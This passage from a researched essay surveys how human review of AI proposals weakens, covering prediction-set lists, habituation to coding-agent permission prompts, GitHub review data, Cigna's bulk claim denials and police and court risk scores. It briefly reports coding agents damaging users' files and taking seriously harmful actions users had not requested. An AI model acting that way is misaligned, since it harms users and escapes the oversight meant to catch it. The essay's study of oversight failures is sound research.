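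Higher average accuracy can hide a particular kind of harm. A doctor who would have recognised ketoacidosis alone will get the case wrong if a strict list leaves it out. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, define harm as failing with the system where one would have succeeded without it. Under the same assumption about shorter lists, the harm rate is the share of cases in which two things are true:

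- the person's unassisted answer is right
- the list omits that answer.

In the example with 50 omissions per 1,000 cases, the harm rate is 3% if people working alone would have got 30 of those 50 right. A designer can estimate this rate from unassisted answers before anyone uses the system, then choose a threshold that keeps it below a limit. Using data from two earlier studies, Straitouri and colleagues found a trade-off between accuracy and harm, so a stricter limit on harm can mean fewer correct decisions.

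The results from noisy photographs may not apply to experts, because the participants were members of the public and a specialist might make better use of an "Other" option. A hospital could also hardly stop a doctor from entering a diagnosis she was sure of. There is less evidence from professionals, but Straitouri and colleagues cite a study of a Google tool that lists possible skin conditions. Physicians and nurses who used it improved their diagnoses in one of every eight to ten cases.

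### Restricting actions in a wildfire game

A label is a single decision, but many reviewers approve a series of actions, each of which changes what they face next. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* tested a strict list in this setting. Its 1,600 participants each played ten rounds of a forest-fire game on a grid of 100 tiles. At each step, the player put out one burning tile, then the fire spread at random to some neighbouring tiles.

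An AI trained on the game scored every burning tile, and the system rescaled the scores from 0 for the worst tile to 1 for the best. The player could choose only tiles whose scores were within a set distance of the best score. The system also added a small random amount to the score of every tile except the best, which made it easier for the researchers to search for the best distance. Players did best when the system offered only tiles within about 0.1 of the top score.

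With that setting, people did 29.65% better than people playing without restrictions and 2.31% better than the AI playing alone, on a measure that penalised every tile that caught fire. Most of the improvement came from the AI, which was far better than the unaided players, but the players also contributed by choosing among actions that the AI had scored almost equally.

This is good evidence that a restricted choice can produce better decisions than either the person or the AI alone. But the evidence comes from one simplified game that participants learned in a short tutorial. Someone who has fought real fires for 20 years might lose more from the restriction, because they would more often know that a forbidden action was the right one.

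### How restricted choice feels to the person choosing

A system that improves decisions in a short experiment may still make a job worse to do over many years. In *Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024), 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone. In each of ten scenarios, the drone ran into trouble, such as a low battery or strong wind, and the participant had seven seconds to choose an action. Everyone saw the same six actions, but the AI had greyed out none, two, four or five of them, depending on the participant's group.

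People with only one available action felt less autonomous than everyone else and found the work less meaningful than people with two or six actions did. Both differences grew with repetition. After the first scenario, people with six actions rated their autonomy 0.45 points higher on a seven-point scale than people with one action. After the ninth, the difference was 0.88 points. For meaningfulness, it grew from 0.31 to 0.71 points. Enjoyment of the task did not differ significantly between the groups.

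The group given only one action made the most accurate decisions, but the researchers had guaranteed this by always leaving the right action available in the nine scenarios they scored. The experiment therefore can't show how much a fallible AI would improve accuracy. Among people who had a choice, each extra point of felt autonomy was associated with about five percentage points more correct decisions, although doing well may have made people feel more autonomous.

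Having two actions to choose from was enough to avoid most of the loss of autonomy. But prediction sets get shorter as the AI becomes more confident, and in the trial by Cresswell and colleagues, people gained most from lists with only one item. If such a list is also strict, so that people can't choose anything outside it, they have nothing left to decide. Participants in the study by Faas and colleagues found that condition the least meaningful.

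Drafting and brainstorming raise the related question of whether people feel the result is theirs. Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Partnering with Generative AI*, asked 486 people for new uses for car parts such as cameras and sensors. In the AI-led version, participants wrote an idea of up to ten words, a language model rewrote it, and they could edit the result. In two human-led versions, participants wrote the final idea themselves. The model suggested alternatives and improvements in one version, and provided analogies and questions in the other. Other groups had an ordinary chatbot or no help. Four people who worked in innovation at a car manufacturer rated the ideas.

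| Help from the AI | Quality | Variety | Ownership (1–7) | Mental effort (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrites the idea | 3.11 | 0.309 | 5.03 | 41 |
| Asks questions | 2.96 | 0.379 | 5.71 | 60 |
| Makes suggestions | 2.78 | 0.333 | 5.24 | 58 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 2.70 | 0.378 | 4.99 | 50 |
| None | 2.68 | 0.343 | 6.11 | 57 |

Variety means how far each idea's meaning was from the group's average, as measured by another language model. Only the rewriting and questioning versions led to significantly better ideas than no help. Rewriting took the least effort, but it made the ideas more alike and left people with less sense of ownership than questioning did. Maier and colleagues also closely examined 20 conversations from each AI group. In the rewriting group, 90% of people simply accepted the model's version. Most people who received suggestions added only minor details or nothing.

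In a second experiment, 640 people invented products for students. One group did something closer to choosing from a list, picking from AI-written alternatives in two rounds. Their ideas were better than those of people without help, but they felt much less ownership of them (by 1.33 standard deviations) than people whom the AI had questioned.

Participants gave these ratings straight after the task, so the feeling may not last. In a study by Zindulka and colleagues, people who had used a chatbot often believed a week later that its ideas had been their own.

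### Whether people can still produce options themselves

None of the experiments on lists and restricted actions measured whether people could later produce good options themselves. They scored the decisions people made under a restriction, or compared those decisions with the ones made by people who had never been restricted. Labelling tasks could hardly have tested the ability to produce options, because the researchers had fixed the possible answers in advance. A doctor who has to think of a diagnosis has no such list, and choosing from one gives her less practice at thinking of diagnoses herself.

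No published study appears to test directly how choosing from an AI's options affects people's later ability to produce their own. A suitable experiment would have one group choose from an AI's lists for weeks while another produced its own options, then ask both to produce options alone. The public wildfire data might provide a small first clue, because players met several settings over their ten games and some probably played without restrictions after playing with them. The main analysis compares the settings, but not the order in which people played them.

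The closest experiment is in *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (Kumar, Jordan and colleagues, 2024), which asked 460 people to think of unusual uses for everyday objects, such as a shoe or a tyre, with two minutes for each. For the first three objects, one group saw seven ideas from an AI, another saw seven strategies for finding ideas, and a third had no help. After playing the video game Snake for a minute, everyone worked on a new object without help.

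When working alone, people who had seen the AI's ideas did about as well as people who had never had help, with no significant difference in the originality or number of their ideas. They also found the last object easier. People who had seen strategies produced ideas that were less original and more alike than those of the group without help.

The result for lists of ideas is mildly reassuring but not conclusive. Participants could use or ignore the AI's ideas, and many seem to have ignored them. They submitted nearly two fewer ideas per object than the AI had shown them, and their ideas were about half a point less original on a five-point scale than the AI's. They therefore probably kept producing their own ideas while they could see the list, which a reviewer limited to the listed options can't do. Three short exposures and a one-minute break are also weak evidence about the effects of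 a year of choosing from lists at work.

A list-based system could instead require people to produce options first. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) describes a method in which a person proposes a set of answers and an algorithm combines it with the AI's predictions into a single list. The method has safeguards against making the person's set worse. It is meant to make the list more reliable, but it would also give a doctor a reason to think of ketoacidosis before seeing the AI's suggestions.

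## Why scrutiny falls as approvals accumulate

The more accurate the AI is, the more often a reviewer's check only confirms what was already right, so some decline in scrutiny is sensible. For example, a doctor who works out her own diagnosis before opening the AI's list spends time on every case, though the list usually contains her answer anyway. But people may also stop looking because they are bored, hurried or used to clicking "approve". They raise fewer objections either way, so a drop in objections doesn't show why scrutiny fell.

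### When checking pays

As before, *a* is the AI's accuracy and *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer catches. Let *L* be the loss from a missed error and *k* the cost of checking. Checking pays when

(1 − a) × c × L > k

The left side is the average loss that a check prevents. Suppose a programmer needs 2 minutes to check a code change, finds 60% of the errors, and loses 60 minutes to each error she misses. If the AI is right 90% of the time, a check saves her 0.1 × 0.6 × 60 = 3.6 minutes on average. If it is right 97% of the time, a check saves about 1.1 minutes, which is less than it costs. The break-even accuracy is

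a* = 1 − k / (c × L) = 1 − 2/36 ≈ 94.4%

Above that level, she saves time by accepting everything unread. (The formula assumes that checking never leads her to overturn a good proposal. If it sometimes does, the break-even point is lower.)

The break-even point depends heavily on the other three quantities:

| Situation | Errors found | Loss per missed error | Cost of a check | Checking stops paying above |
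|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful check | 60% | 1 hour | 2 minutes | 94.4% |
| Careful check, very costly error | 60% | 100 hours | 2 minutes | 99.94% |
| Careful check, error hard to see | 10% | 1 hour | 2 minutes | 66.7% |
| Quick skim | 10% | 1 hour | 6 seconds | 98.3% |

If the programmer can choose between the careful check and the skim, and a missed error sets her back an hour, the careful check is better until the AI's accuracy reaches about 93.7%. From there to 98.3% she should skim, and above that she should approve without checking. A rational reviewer of a steadily improving AI would therefore move from reading to skimming to approving without checking, and so would a reviewer who was getting careless.

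Errors that are hard to see are a problem with coding agents. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging users' files, and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let actions go ahead without a prompt, and in 31 the prompt showed only the command and not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but the prompt doesn't show what the script contains. Users who get hundreds of such prompts in a session have little reason to study each one.

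Reviewers also have to estimate the AI's accuracy, and their estimates may have little to do with experience. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) reports a survey in which 70% of respondents said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. People who used the tools were not detectably more or less likely than others to think mistakes were frequent. However, the odds of believing that generative AI often makes mistakes were nearly four times lower among people who found it very useful than among people who did not find it useful.

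Even someone who keeps count may overestimate the AI's accuracy, because she can only count the errors she notices. Suppose the AI in the programmer's case is right 92% of the time. Checking still saves her 2.9 minutes on average. But she catches only 60% of the errors, or about 5 in every 100 proposals, so the AI seems to her to be right 95% of the time. That is above the break-even point, so she stops checking. She then catches no errors, and the AI seems perfect until one of its mistakes causes visible trouble.

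### Rare errors are harder to find

The formula treats *c* as fixed, but people tend to become less likely to find an error as errors become rarer, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original finding by Wolfe and colleagues that people missed 7% of targets when 50% of searches contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

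Experts show the same pattern at work. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of 14 hospital radiologists. They spread the cases over nine months so that only about 1% of the scans the radiologists read showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the 50 cancers. Nine months later, six of them read all 100 scans in one session, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six.

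In the later session, unlike in the earlier setting, the radiologists knew they were in a study and that no patient depended on them. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made the radiologists less motivated, so it is unlikely to explain why they found more.

One explanation for the effect is that people want more evidence before they report a target they don't expect. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more willing to answer that nothing was there, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. The shift was larger when people learned after every search whether they had been right, perhaps because the feedback nearly always confirmed that there was nothing to find. A programmer who approves a safe command gets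 similar feedback when the command runs and nothing breaks. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the published results may exaggerate the shift's size.

People's attention may also drift. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, analysed 60 people who had searched 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls. After a quarter of the displays, participants reported whether they had just been thinking about something else. Those who saw a T in 10% of displays missed it more often than those who saw one in half of them, and in most of the analyses mind wandering accounted for most of the difference. These participants got no feedback on their answers, and Caruso and colleagues found that the shift was smaller without feedback, so both explanations may be right.

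Adding reviewers doesn't necessarily help. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) compares the individual and combined judgements of people who label data. Combining judgements usually reduced the number of missed targets. The exception was a study in which targets made up 10% of cases and individuals missed more than half of them. This follows from how majority voting works. If five people each independently miss 40% of the errors, a majority vote misses 32%, but if they each miss 55%, the vote misses 59%.

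These experiments tested searching and labelling rather than reviewing an AI's proposals, although detection software had marked the mammograms in the hospital study. The tasks most resemble the work of a reviewer who scans many similar items for an occasional fault. They are less like reading a long draft, where an error may be a missing sentence that leaves nothing on the page to spot.

### Alert fatigue in clinics

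A related problem occurs in hospitals, where record systems and monitors warn staff about dangerous drug combinations, overdue tests and abnormal readings. Staff who get many warnings begin to dismiss them. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* defines this alert fatigue as overriding more alerts and thinking less about each one. It describes a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts a shift overrode more alerts and reported a greater loss of vigilance than nurses who received fewer than 10. The study relied partly on nurses' self-reports at one point in time, so it can't show that the alerts caused the difference.

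Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, distinguish two possible causes. Staff may be overloaded by too much complex work and too many uninformative alerts, or desensitised by seeing the same alert so many times. A lighter workload should help overloaded staff, but desensitised staff could still miss a familiar warning on a quiet day.

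Timing also matters. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, staff described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared as they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it for another purpose. In the 48 studies of monitoring-device alerts covered by *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, the effects were mainly negative in 30 and positive in 14. Some staff ignored alarms that could have meant a patient was getting worse, and in some cases deliberately disabled alarms.

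A coding agent's permission prompt creates the conditions for both alert fatigue, which develops because most alerts are false, and routine approval, which develops because most proposals are right. The prompt proposes a command that is probably fine. By interrupting the user, it also warns that the command might be harmful, and this warning is nearly always a false alarm.

### A dangerous command among routine prompts

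The study that Anthropic published in August 2026 tested whether people notice when such a warning is real. The company hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a specially built test environment. The testers knew that somebody was evaluating them, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. (Approving it did no harm, because only the text of the prompt had changed.)

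Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. Testers refused it about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% of the time after 50 or more prompts.

The fall from 17% to 5% is what one would expect if people become habituated, but it explains only a small part of the failure, because about five in six testers approved the dangerous command even when it came early. Each tester saw only one such command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Those who had already answered 50 prompts may have been faster or less careful from the start. The comparison therefore doesn't meet Wang and Baiocchi's definition of a habituation effect, which requires similar groups.

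The test environment may also have made people less careful than they would be at work. The testers had no code of their own to lose, so *L* was close to zero and they gained little by reading each prompt. Still, the 97% approval rate among Claude Code users suggests that people seldom object on real projects either. That rate covers only the prompts users still see. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that allowed some commands to run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

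The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they still judge some of its proposals. The checking formula could explain why. If rejection rates roughly showed how often something is wrong, then with the programmer's figures for *c* and *L*, checking a plan would save 14 minutes and checking a command only about one minute. But users may also reject a plan because reading it changed their mind about what they want, so a rejected plan doesn't always contain an error.

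Anthropic has an interest in these results, because it published them to explain why it was replacing manual approval with an automated check. That check blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. The company also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

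People refused a larger share of bad actions than Anthropic's testers did in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), an experiment in which participants supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. Those who had to decide on every action refused about 60% of the 238 that overreached, approving the other 96. Unlike Anthropic's testers, who saw one bad action and also had a coding job to do, these participants each saw seven and had only to supervise the agent. Either difference could have kept them more alert, and the bad actions were also different.

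Programmers' own accounts suggest that they check less partly to save effort sensibly and partly out of habit. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read them carefully, 20.6% said they approved by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. Most (76.6%) looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, which is where effort is best spent according to the formula. But one interviewee said that after many similar requests, "I stopped caring", and others mentioned deadlines. Salerno and colleagues conclude that tools shouldn't treat repeated approval as evidence of what a user wants.

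### Seven months of reviewing AI-written code

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested whether scrutiny falls in the same people over time. They used records from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Coding agents there submit pull requests, which are proposed changes that somebody has to accept before they become part of a project. The researchers selected 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten of these requests between January and July 2025, for a total of 11,429 reviews. They divided each person's reviews into ten equal groups (deciles), from earliest to latest.

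| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Changes requested | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Inline comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

Approval rose by 14.5 percentage points between the two extremes, and comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%. Approval rose less between the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews, from 30.1% to 36.8%. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving and 28% became less so.

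Yu and colleagues consider three explanations: reviewers had good reason to trust the agents more, they had too much work, or they had fallen into a habit of approving.

The case against earned trust rests on several controls, which don't rule out that the agents' code improved. The size of the proposed changes stayed about the same, so the agents weren't simply submitting smaller ones, but changes of the same size can still be better. Approval of code written by humans in the same projects did not rise, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general, but this is also what we would expect if only the agents improved. All of the agents that Yu and colleagues analysed individually received updates during 2025.

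In a further control, approval followed the number of reviews a person had done more closely than the calendar date, which suggests a change in the reviewer. But the two effects are hard to separate, because review count and date rise together for any one person and the median reviewer had done only 17 reviews. Among people who had reviewed more than one agent, approval rose by similar amounts for Codex, Copilot and Devin (8.7 to 9.8 points). This also fits a change in the reviewer, but the agents could have improved at a similar pace.

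The evidence for workload as an explanation is that the median time between the opening of a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 hours in the earlier half to 13.5 hours in the later half. A growing backlog could explain the longer wait, and reviewers might approve more to clear it. But the measure includes the time before a reviewer looked at the request, so it doesn't show how long anyone spent reading. There was also no significant link between longer waits and approval.

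Yu and colleagues favour habit as the explanation, mainly because reviewers whose approval rate rose the most also tended to reduce their comments the most (a correlation of −0.56). They argue that people who had simply gained trust would approve more often but inspect the code as thoroughly as before.

That argument is weak. According to the checking formula, a reviewer with good reason to trust the AI more should inspect its work less. Better code would also give reviewers less to comment on. And part of the correlation may come from how reviews are labelled. Each review is labelled as approved, changes requested or commented, so a larger share of approvals reduces the share that can be labelled as commented.

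In *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, a follow-up on the same reviewers, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) analysed 10,104 comments. They found little change in the language, although they had expected it to deteriorate as people paid less attention. Comments averaged 17.6 words in the first tenth and 17.5 in the last, and they remained about as varied in vocabulary, as technically specific and as likely to ask for something concrete. Reviewers wrote fewer comments, but the ones they wrote seemed as substantial as before. This is slight evidence against habit as the explanation, although a reviewer who had stopped reading would probably leave no comment at all.

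In *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, the researchers found that each person's later comments differed from their earlier ones by more than chance would explain, but people's styles changed in different directions. Some may have been commenting on different kinds of code. Changes in approval also tended to come before changes in technical detail, so a manager watching the wording of comments for an early warning would probably notice the change in approval too late. The paper describes the overall rise in approval as small, at a quarter of a standard deviation.

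Reviewers in these records became more approving of AI-written code, but neither study measured the quality of that code, so they can't show whether this was a mistake. The number of bugs found after approval would be much better evidence. If it stayed level or fell while approval rose, the extra trust was probably justified.

### Approving more and interrupting more

People can also stop approving individual steps because they have begun to supervise in another way. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, compared users of Claude Code with different amounts of experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is one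 stretch of work by the agent, from when it starts until it stops.)

Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users check each action before it happens, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If so, users who approve fewer individual actions aren't necessarily overseeing the agent less.

The settings may partly explain the rise in interruptions, as Anthropic recognises. Users who approve actions one by one can stop the agent by refusing a prompt, so they have little need to interrupt. With automatic approval, interrupting is the only way to stop the agent, so users could interrupt more often while objecting less often overall. People who reach 750 sessions also liked the tool enough to keep using it, and they may have supervised it differently from the start.

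Many interruptions aren't objections. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* lists the common reasons Anthropic found. In 32% of cases, people wanted to supply missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had already received enough help. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they step in with context or a correction in about three turns out of 100.

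Other evidence suggests that people who check fewer steps can still get good results. Among Anthropic's staff, average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This fits the earned-trust explanation well, because staff intervened less as the agent improved.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions and used an AI model to rate how well each user understood the task. The agent took about 12 actions per instruction from experts and five per instruction from novices. Users with at least intermediate expertise reached verified success, meaning firm evidence such as passing tests, in 28% to 33% of sessions, compared with 15% for novices. However, one sign of expertise in the ratings was that the user corrected the agent more than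 the agent corrected the user. Some of the users who gave the agent the most freedom had therefore been rated as experts because they caught the agent's mistakes.

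## How workplaces turn review into sign-off

Someone who reviews an AI's proposals as a job has less choice about how closely to check them than a programmer using a coding agent on her own project. The reviewer's employer decides how many cases she gets, which records she can open and what she must do to reject a proposal. These conditions can lead a careful person to approve nearly everything, even if she hasn't become habituated.

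### What a check is worth to an employee

The earlier checking formula assumed that the person who checks also bears the loss from a missed error. At work, most of the loss usually falls on someone else, such as a patient or a person claiming benefits. Rejecting a proposal can also take extra effort, such as filling in a form or persuading a supervisor. Let *P* be the part of the loss that reaches the reviewer and *r* the effort of rejecting. Checking is then in her own interest only if

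(1 − a) × c × (P − r) > k

Suppose a caseworker reviews an AI's proposals to refuse benefits. The AI is right 90% of the time, and a 2-minute check finds 60% of its errors. A wrong refusal takes up ten hours of people's time in total, but only 20 minutes of that is hers, spent answering the complaint. Rejecting a proposal takes her 15 minutes of paperwork. On average, a check saves her 0.1 × 0.6 × (20 − 15) = 0.3 minutes of later work, which is less than the 2 minutes it takes. Counting everyone's time, it saves 0.1 × 0.6 × (600 − 15) ≈ 35 minutes. If the paperwork took longer than answering the complaint, she would lose time on average even if checking were instant.

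Many caseworkers would check anyway because they care about the claimants, but they would fall behind colleagues who didn't.

Blame can change either *P* or *r*. If a manager holds the caseworker responsible for wrong proposals she approved, *P* rises. If the manager asks questions only when an override turns out badly, *r* rises, and following the system becomes the safe choice. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) cites evidence that people show less automation bias when they are accountable to others.

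The employer also affects how many errors a reviewer can find. Someone who sees only the AI's summary of a case can't notice what the summary left out. Unless they're told how cases turned out, they also have little basis for estimating how often the AI is wrong.

### Insurance claims denied in bulk

The clearest example of too little time comes from the American health insurer Cigna. According to ProPublica, Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 requests for payment in two months of 2022 using a computer program, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours altogether. Spending two minutes on each would have taken 10,000 hours, which is two months of full-time work for about 30 doctors.

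Many states require an insurer's doctors to review a claim before the company rejects it on medical grounds, and regulators told ProPublica they expected those doctors to examine patient records. Cigna's system let its doctors deny a claim without opening the patient's file. Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them* quotes a former Cigna doctor as saying, "We literally click and submit," and that 50 denials took about ten seconds.

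The published figures count only denials, so they don't show how often doctors rejected the program's proposals. But the time doctors spent is better evidence here than a rejection rate would be. They averaged 1.2 seconds per case, so few reviews could have been long. Even if they had spent no time on the other cases, they could have spent two minutes on only one case in a hundred.

According to The Hospitalist, Cigna called a California lawsuit over the program, known as PxDx, "highly questionable" and said it used the technology to verify the coding on standard, low-cost procedures and to pay physicians faster. A doctor's examination might have added little if the program only applied a simple rule correctly, but that would be an argument for changing the legal requirement, which a click doesn't meet.

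Cigna also timed much slower reviews. Company dashboards from early 2022 listed four minutes for a prior authorisation (a request to approve treatment in advance) and four and a half minutes for a decision about hospital discharge, according to a ProPublica article republished by PNHP, a doctors' group that campaigns for public health insurance. Four minutes is 200 times the average for the bulk denials, but Day, a reviewer at the company, recalled medical directors complaining that they couldn't do a good job in that time.

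The doctors probably heard about few of the mistakes. When a patient pays a wrongly denied bill without appealing, the doctor doesn't find out that the denial was wrong.

### Police risk scores in Spain

Spanish police use a program called VioGén to judge how likely a victim of domestic violence is to be attacked again. The New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) explains that an officer enters the victim's answers to a series of questions, and the software produces a score from no risk to extreme risk. Her protection depends on the score.

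Officers can change the risk score, but Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* reports that they keep it in 95% of cases. Eticas, which audits algorithms, had offered the Spanish ministry a free internal audit. The offer led nowhere, so Eticas studied Viogén from outside with a foundation that supports victims.

Workload seems to explain some of this. According to audit findings reproduced by the AI Incident Database, officers raised the score in 5% of cases, and less often when they felt overworked. A woman is in no less danger when the officer is busy, so officers with more time would probably have raised some of the scores that busy ones left unchanged. However, the auditors warned that their sample of victims and lawyers was not representative.

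A woman who knows that the police have rated her risk as low can object and say what the questions missed, but only 35% of the women in Eticas's audit knew their score. The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) reports that the government had not released comprehensive data on how well the system worked. Officers therefore had little evidence of when to distrust it. In January 2025 the government announced a major overhaul of the system.

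Eticas concluded from the 95% figure that the decision was being left to an algorithm. That may be true, but the figure alone can't establish it.

### What a low override rate can mean

People who examine every proposal will still accept nearly all of them if the system is accurate. Consider two invented offices that each review 1,000 yes-or-no proposals:

| | Careful office | Careless office |
|---|---|---|
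| Proposals that are right | 96% | 70% |
| Wrong proposals overridden | 80% (32 cases) | 10% (30 cases) |
| Right proposals overridden | 2% (19 cases) | 3% (21 cases) |
| Total overrides | 51 | 51 |
| Final decisions that are right | 97.3% | 70.9% |

Both offices override about 5% of proposals, the same share as the Spanish police, so an inspector who saw only that rate couldn't tell the offices apart.

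The same ambiguity affects RisCanvi, which estimates the risk that prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Prison professionals make their own assessment and don't have to agree with the algorithm. AlgorithmWatch reports in *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* that they seem to agree with it in the great majority of cases. The legal scholar Martínez Cristóbal argues that automation bias has led professionals using RisCanvi and VioGén to disregard their own judgement. But Castillo Ocaranza, a researcher who has studied RisCanvi, describes it as about as accurate as human experts and well regarded by prison officials, so professionals may have good reason to agree with it.

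Equal accuracy doesn't fully explain the agreement, though. If two assessors are each right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question and make their mistakes independently, they agree in only 68% of cases. They agree more often if they rely on the same evidence, as the professionals and the algorithm partly do, or if one follows the other. Castillo Ocaranza also found the tool more lenient than the experts, which suggests the experts would sometimes disagree with it if they worked alone.

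Sometimes people exercise their judgement before the system produces anything. Poland used to sort unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could get. HIIG, a German research institute, explains that a computer calculated the profile from fixed interview answers, with 22 to choose from for the main obstacle to finding work. The rules made it difficult to change a person's profile afterwards. But *Changing social citizenship through information technology* points out that staff had to make many discretionary judgements about people to use the system at all. A clerk who disagreed with a likely result could, in principle, have chosen a different answer, and this would not have been counted as an override.

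Polish job centre staff could have left the profiles unchanged without trusting them. In a government evaluation cited in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, 44% of local job centres said profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed.

### A judge with and without the recommendation

To measure how much a recommendation influences people, researchers can hide it in some cases and see how often people would have agreed with it anyway. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes such a test in Dane County, Wisconsin, at the hearings that decide what happens to people after an arrest. For every case, court staff calculated risk scores that estimated whether the person would miss a court date or commit a new crime. They gave the judge the scores and an accompanying recommendation only if the case number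 was even.

The recommendation was either cash bail, which the person must deposit to be released, or a signature bond, which requires only a signed promise to return to court. The judge always had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and sometimes heard from the lawyers about the person's job, family or criminal history.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compared the judge's decisions with the recommendations in 1,891 cases. The shares below are calculated from the paper's counts.

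| Recommendation | Judge departed from it when it was hidden | Judge departed from it when it was shown |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 89 of 599 (14.9%) | 70 of 613 (11.4%) |
| Cash bail | 195 of 344 (56.7%) | 162 of 335 (48.4%) |
| Either | 284 of 943 (30.1%) | 232 of 948 (24.5%) |

The judge's decisions matched the algorithm's recommendation about 75% of the time when the judge could see it and 70% of the time when it was hidden, so showing it changed the result in only about one case in 18. Without the hidden cases for comparison, a reader might have concluded that the judge mostly deferred to the algorithm.

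The judge was right not to follow the recommendations more closely. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that following them automatically would have led to more errors than the judge made, especially by requiring cash bail from people who would have stayed out of trouble without it. They also found that seeing the recommendations didn't reduce the judge's errors.

Judges can't easily learn this from experience, because a judge who imposes cash bail never finds out what the person would have done without it. Random assignment still let the researchers compare error rates with and without the scores.

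The final summary, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), reports modest shifts towards the recommendations. For example, among people with a high score for new crime (5 out of 6), the share given signature bonds fell from 58% to 45%. Yet new crimes, missed court dates and days in jail didn't change significantly. Griffin and colleagues say this is probably because the scores distinguished poorly between high and low risk and because bail made little difference. They estimate that bail could have deterred only about 5% of the people arrested. If so, even a perfect review of the recommendations could hardly have changed these outcomes.

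This evidence comes from one county, but Dyevre's *Man and Machine* (2026) reviews the wider research and also concludes that such tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

Reviewers who often override a tool may still be using poor judgement. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of bail decisions in Kentucky in which judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones.

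### Child-welfare staff and a faulty score

De-Arteaga and colleagues studied whether staff override the right proposals. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, a program has given most reports a risk score from 1 to 20. If the program scores the risk that a child will be removed from home at 18 or above, it labels the case a "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

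After the launch, the county discovered that a technical fault had caused some scores to be miscalculated. This let De-Arteaga and colleagues compare the scores workers saw with the scores they should have seen. Their data covered 11,802 reports, excluding those the county was legally required to investigate.

Workers investigated 66% of the cases labelled mandatory and overrode the label in the other 34%, despite needing extra approval to do so. When the fault had caused the label, they overrode it in 43% of cases. They were therefore somewhat better than chance at spotting wrong labels, but they also overrode many correct ones.

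Workers did better when the score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, compared with around 30% of the others. These extra investigations seem to have been worthwhile, since over half of the underestimated cases they investigated led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the other investigated cases in that range.

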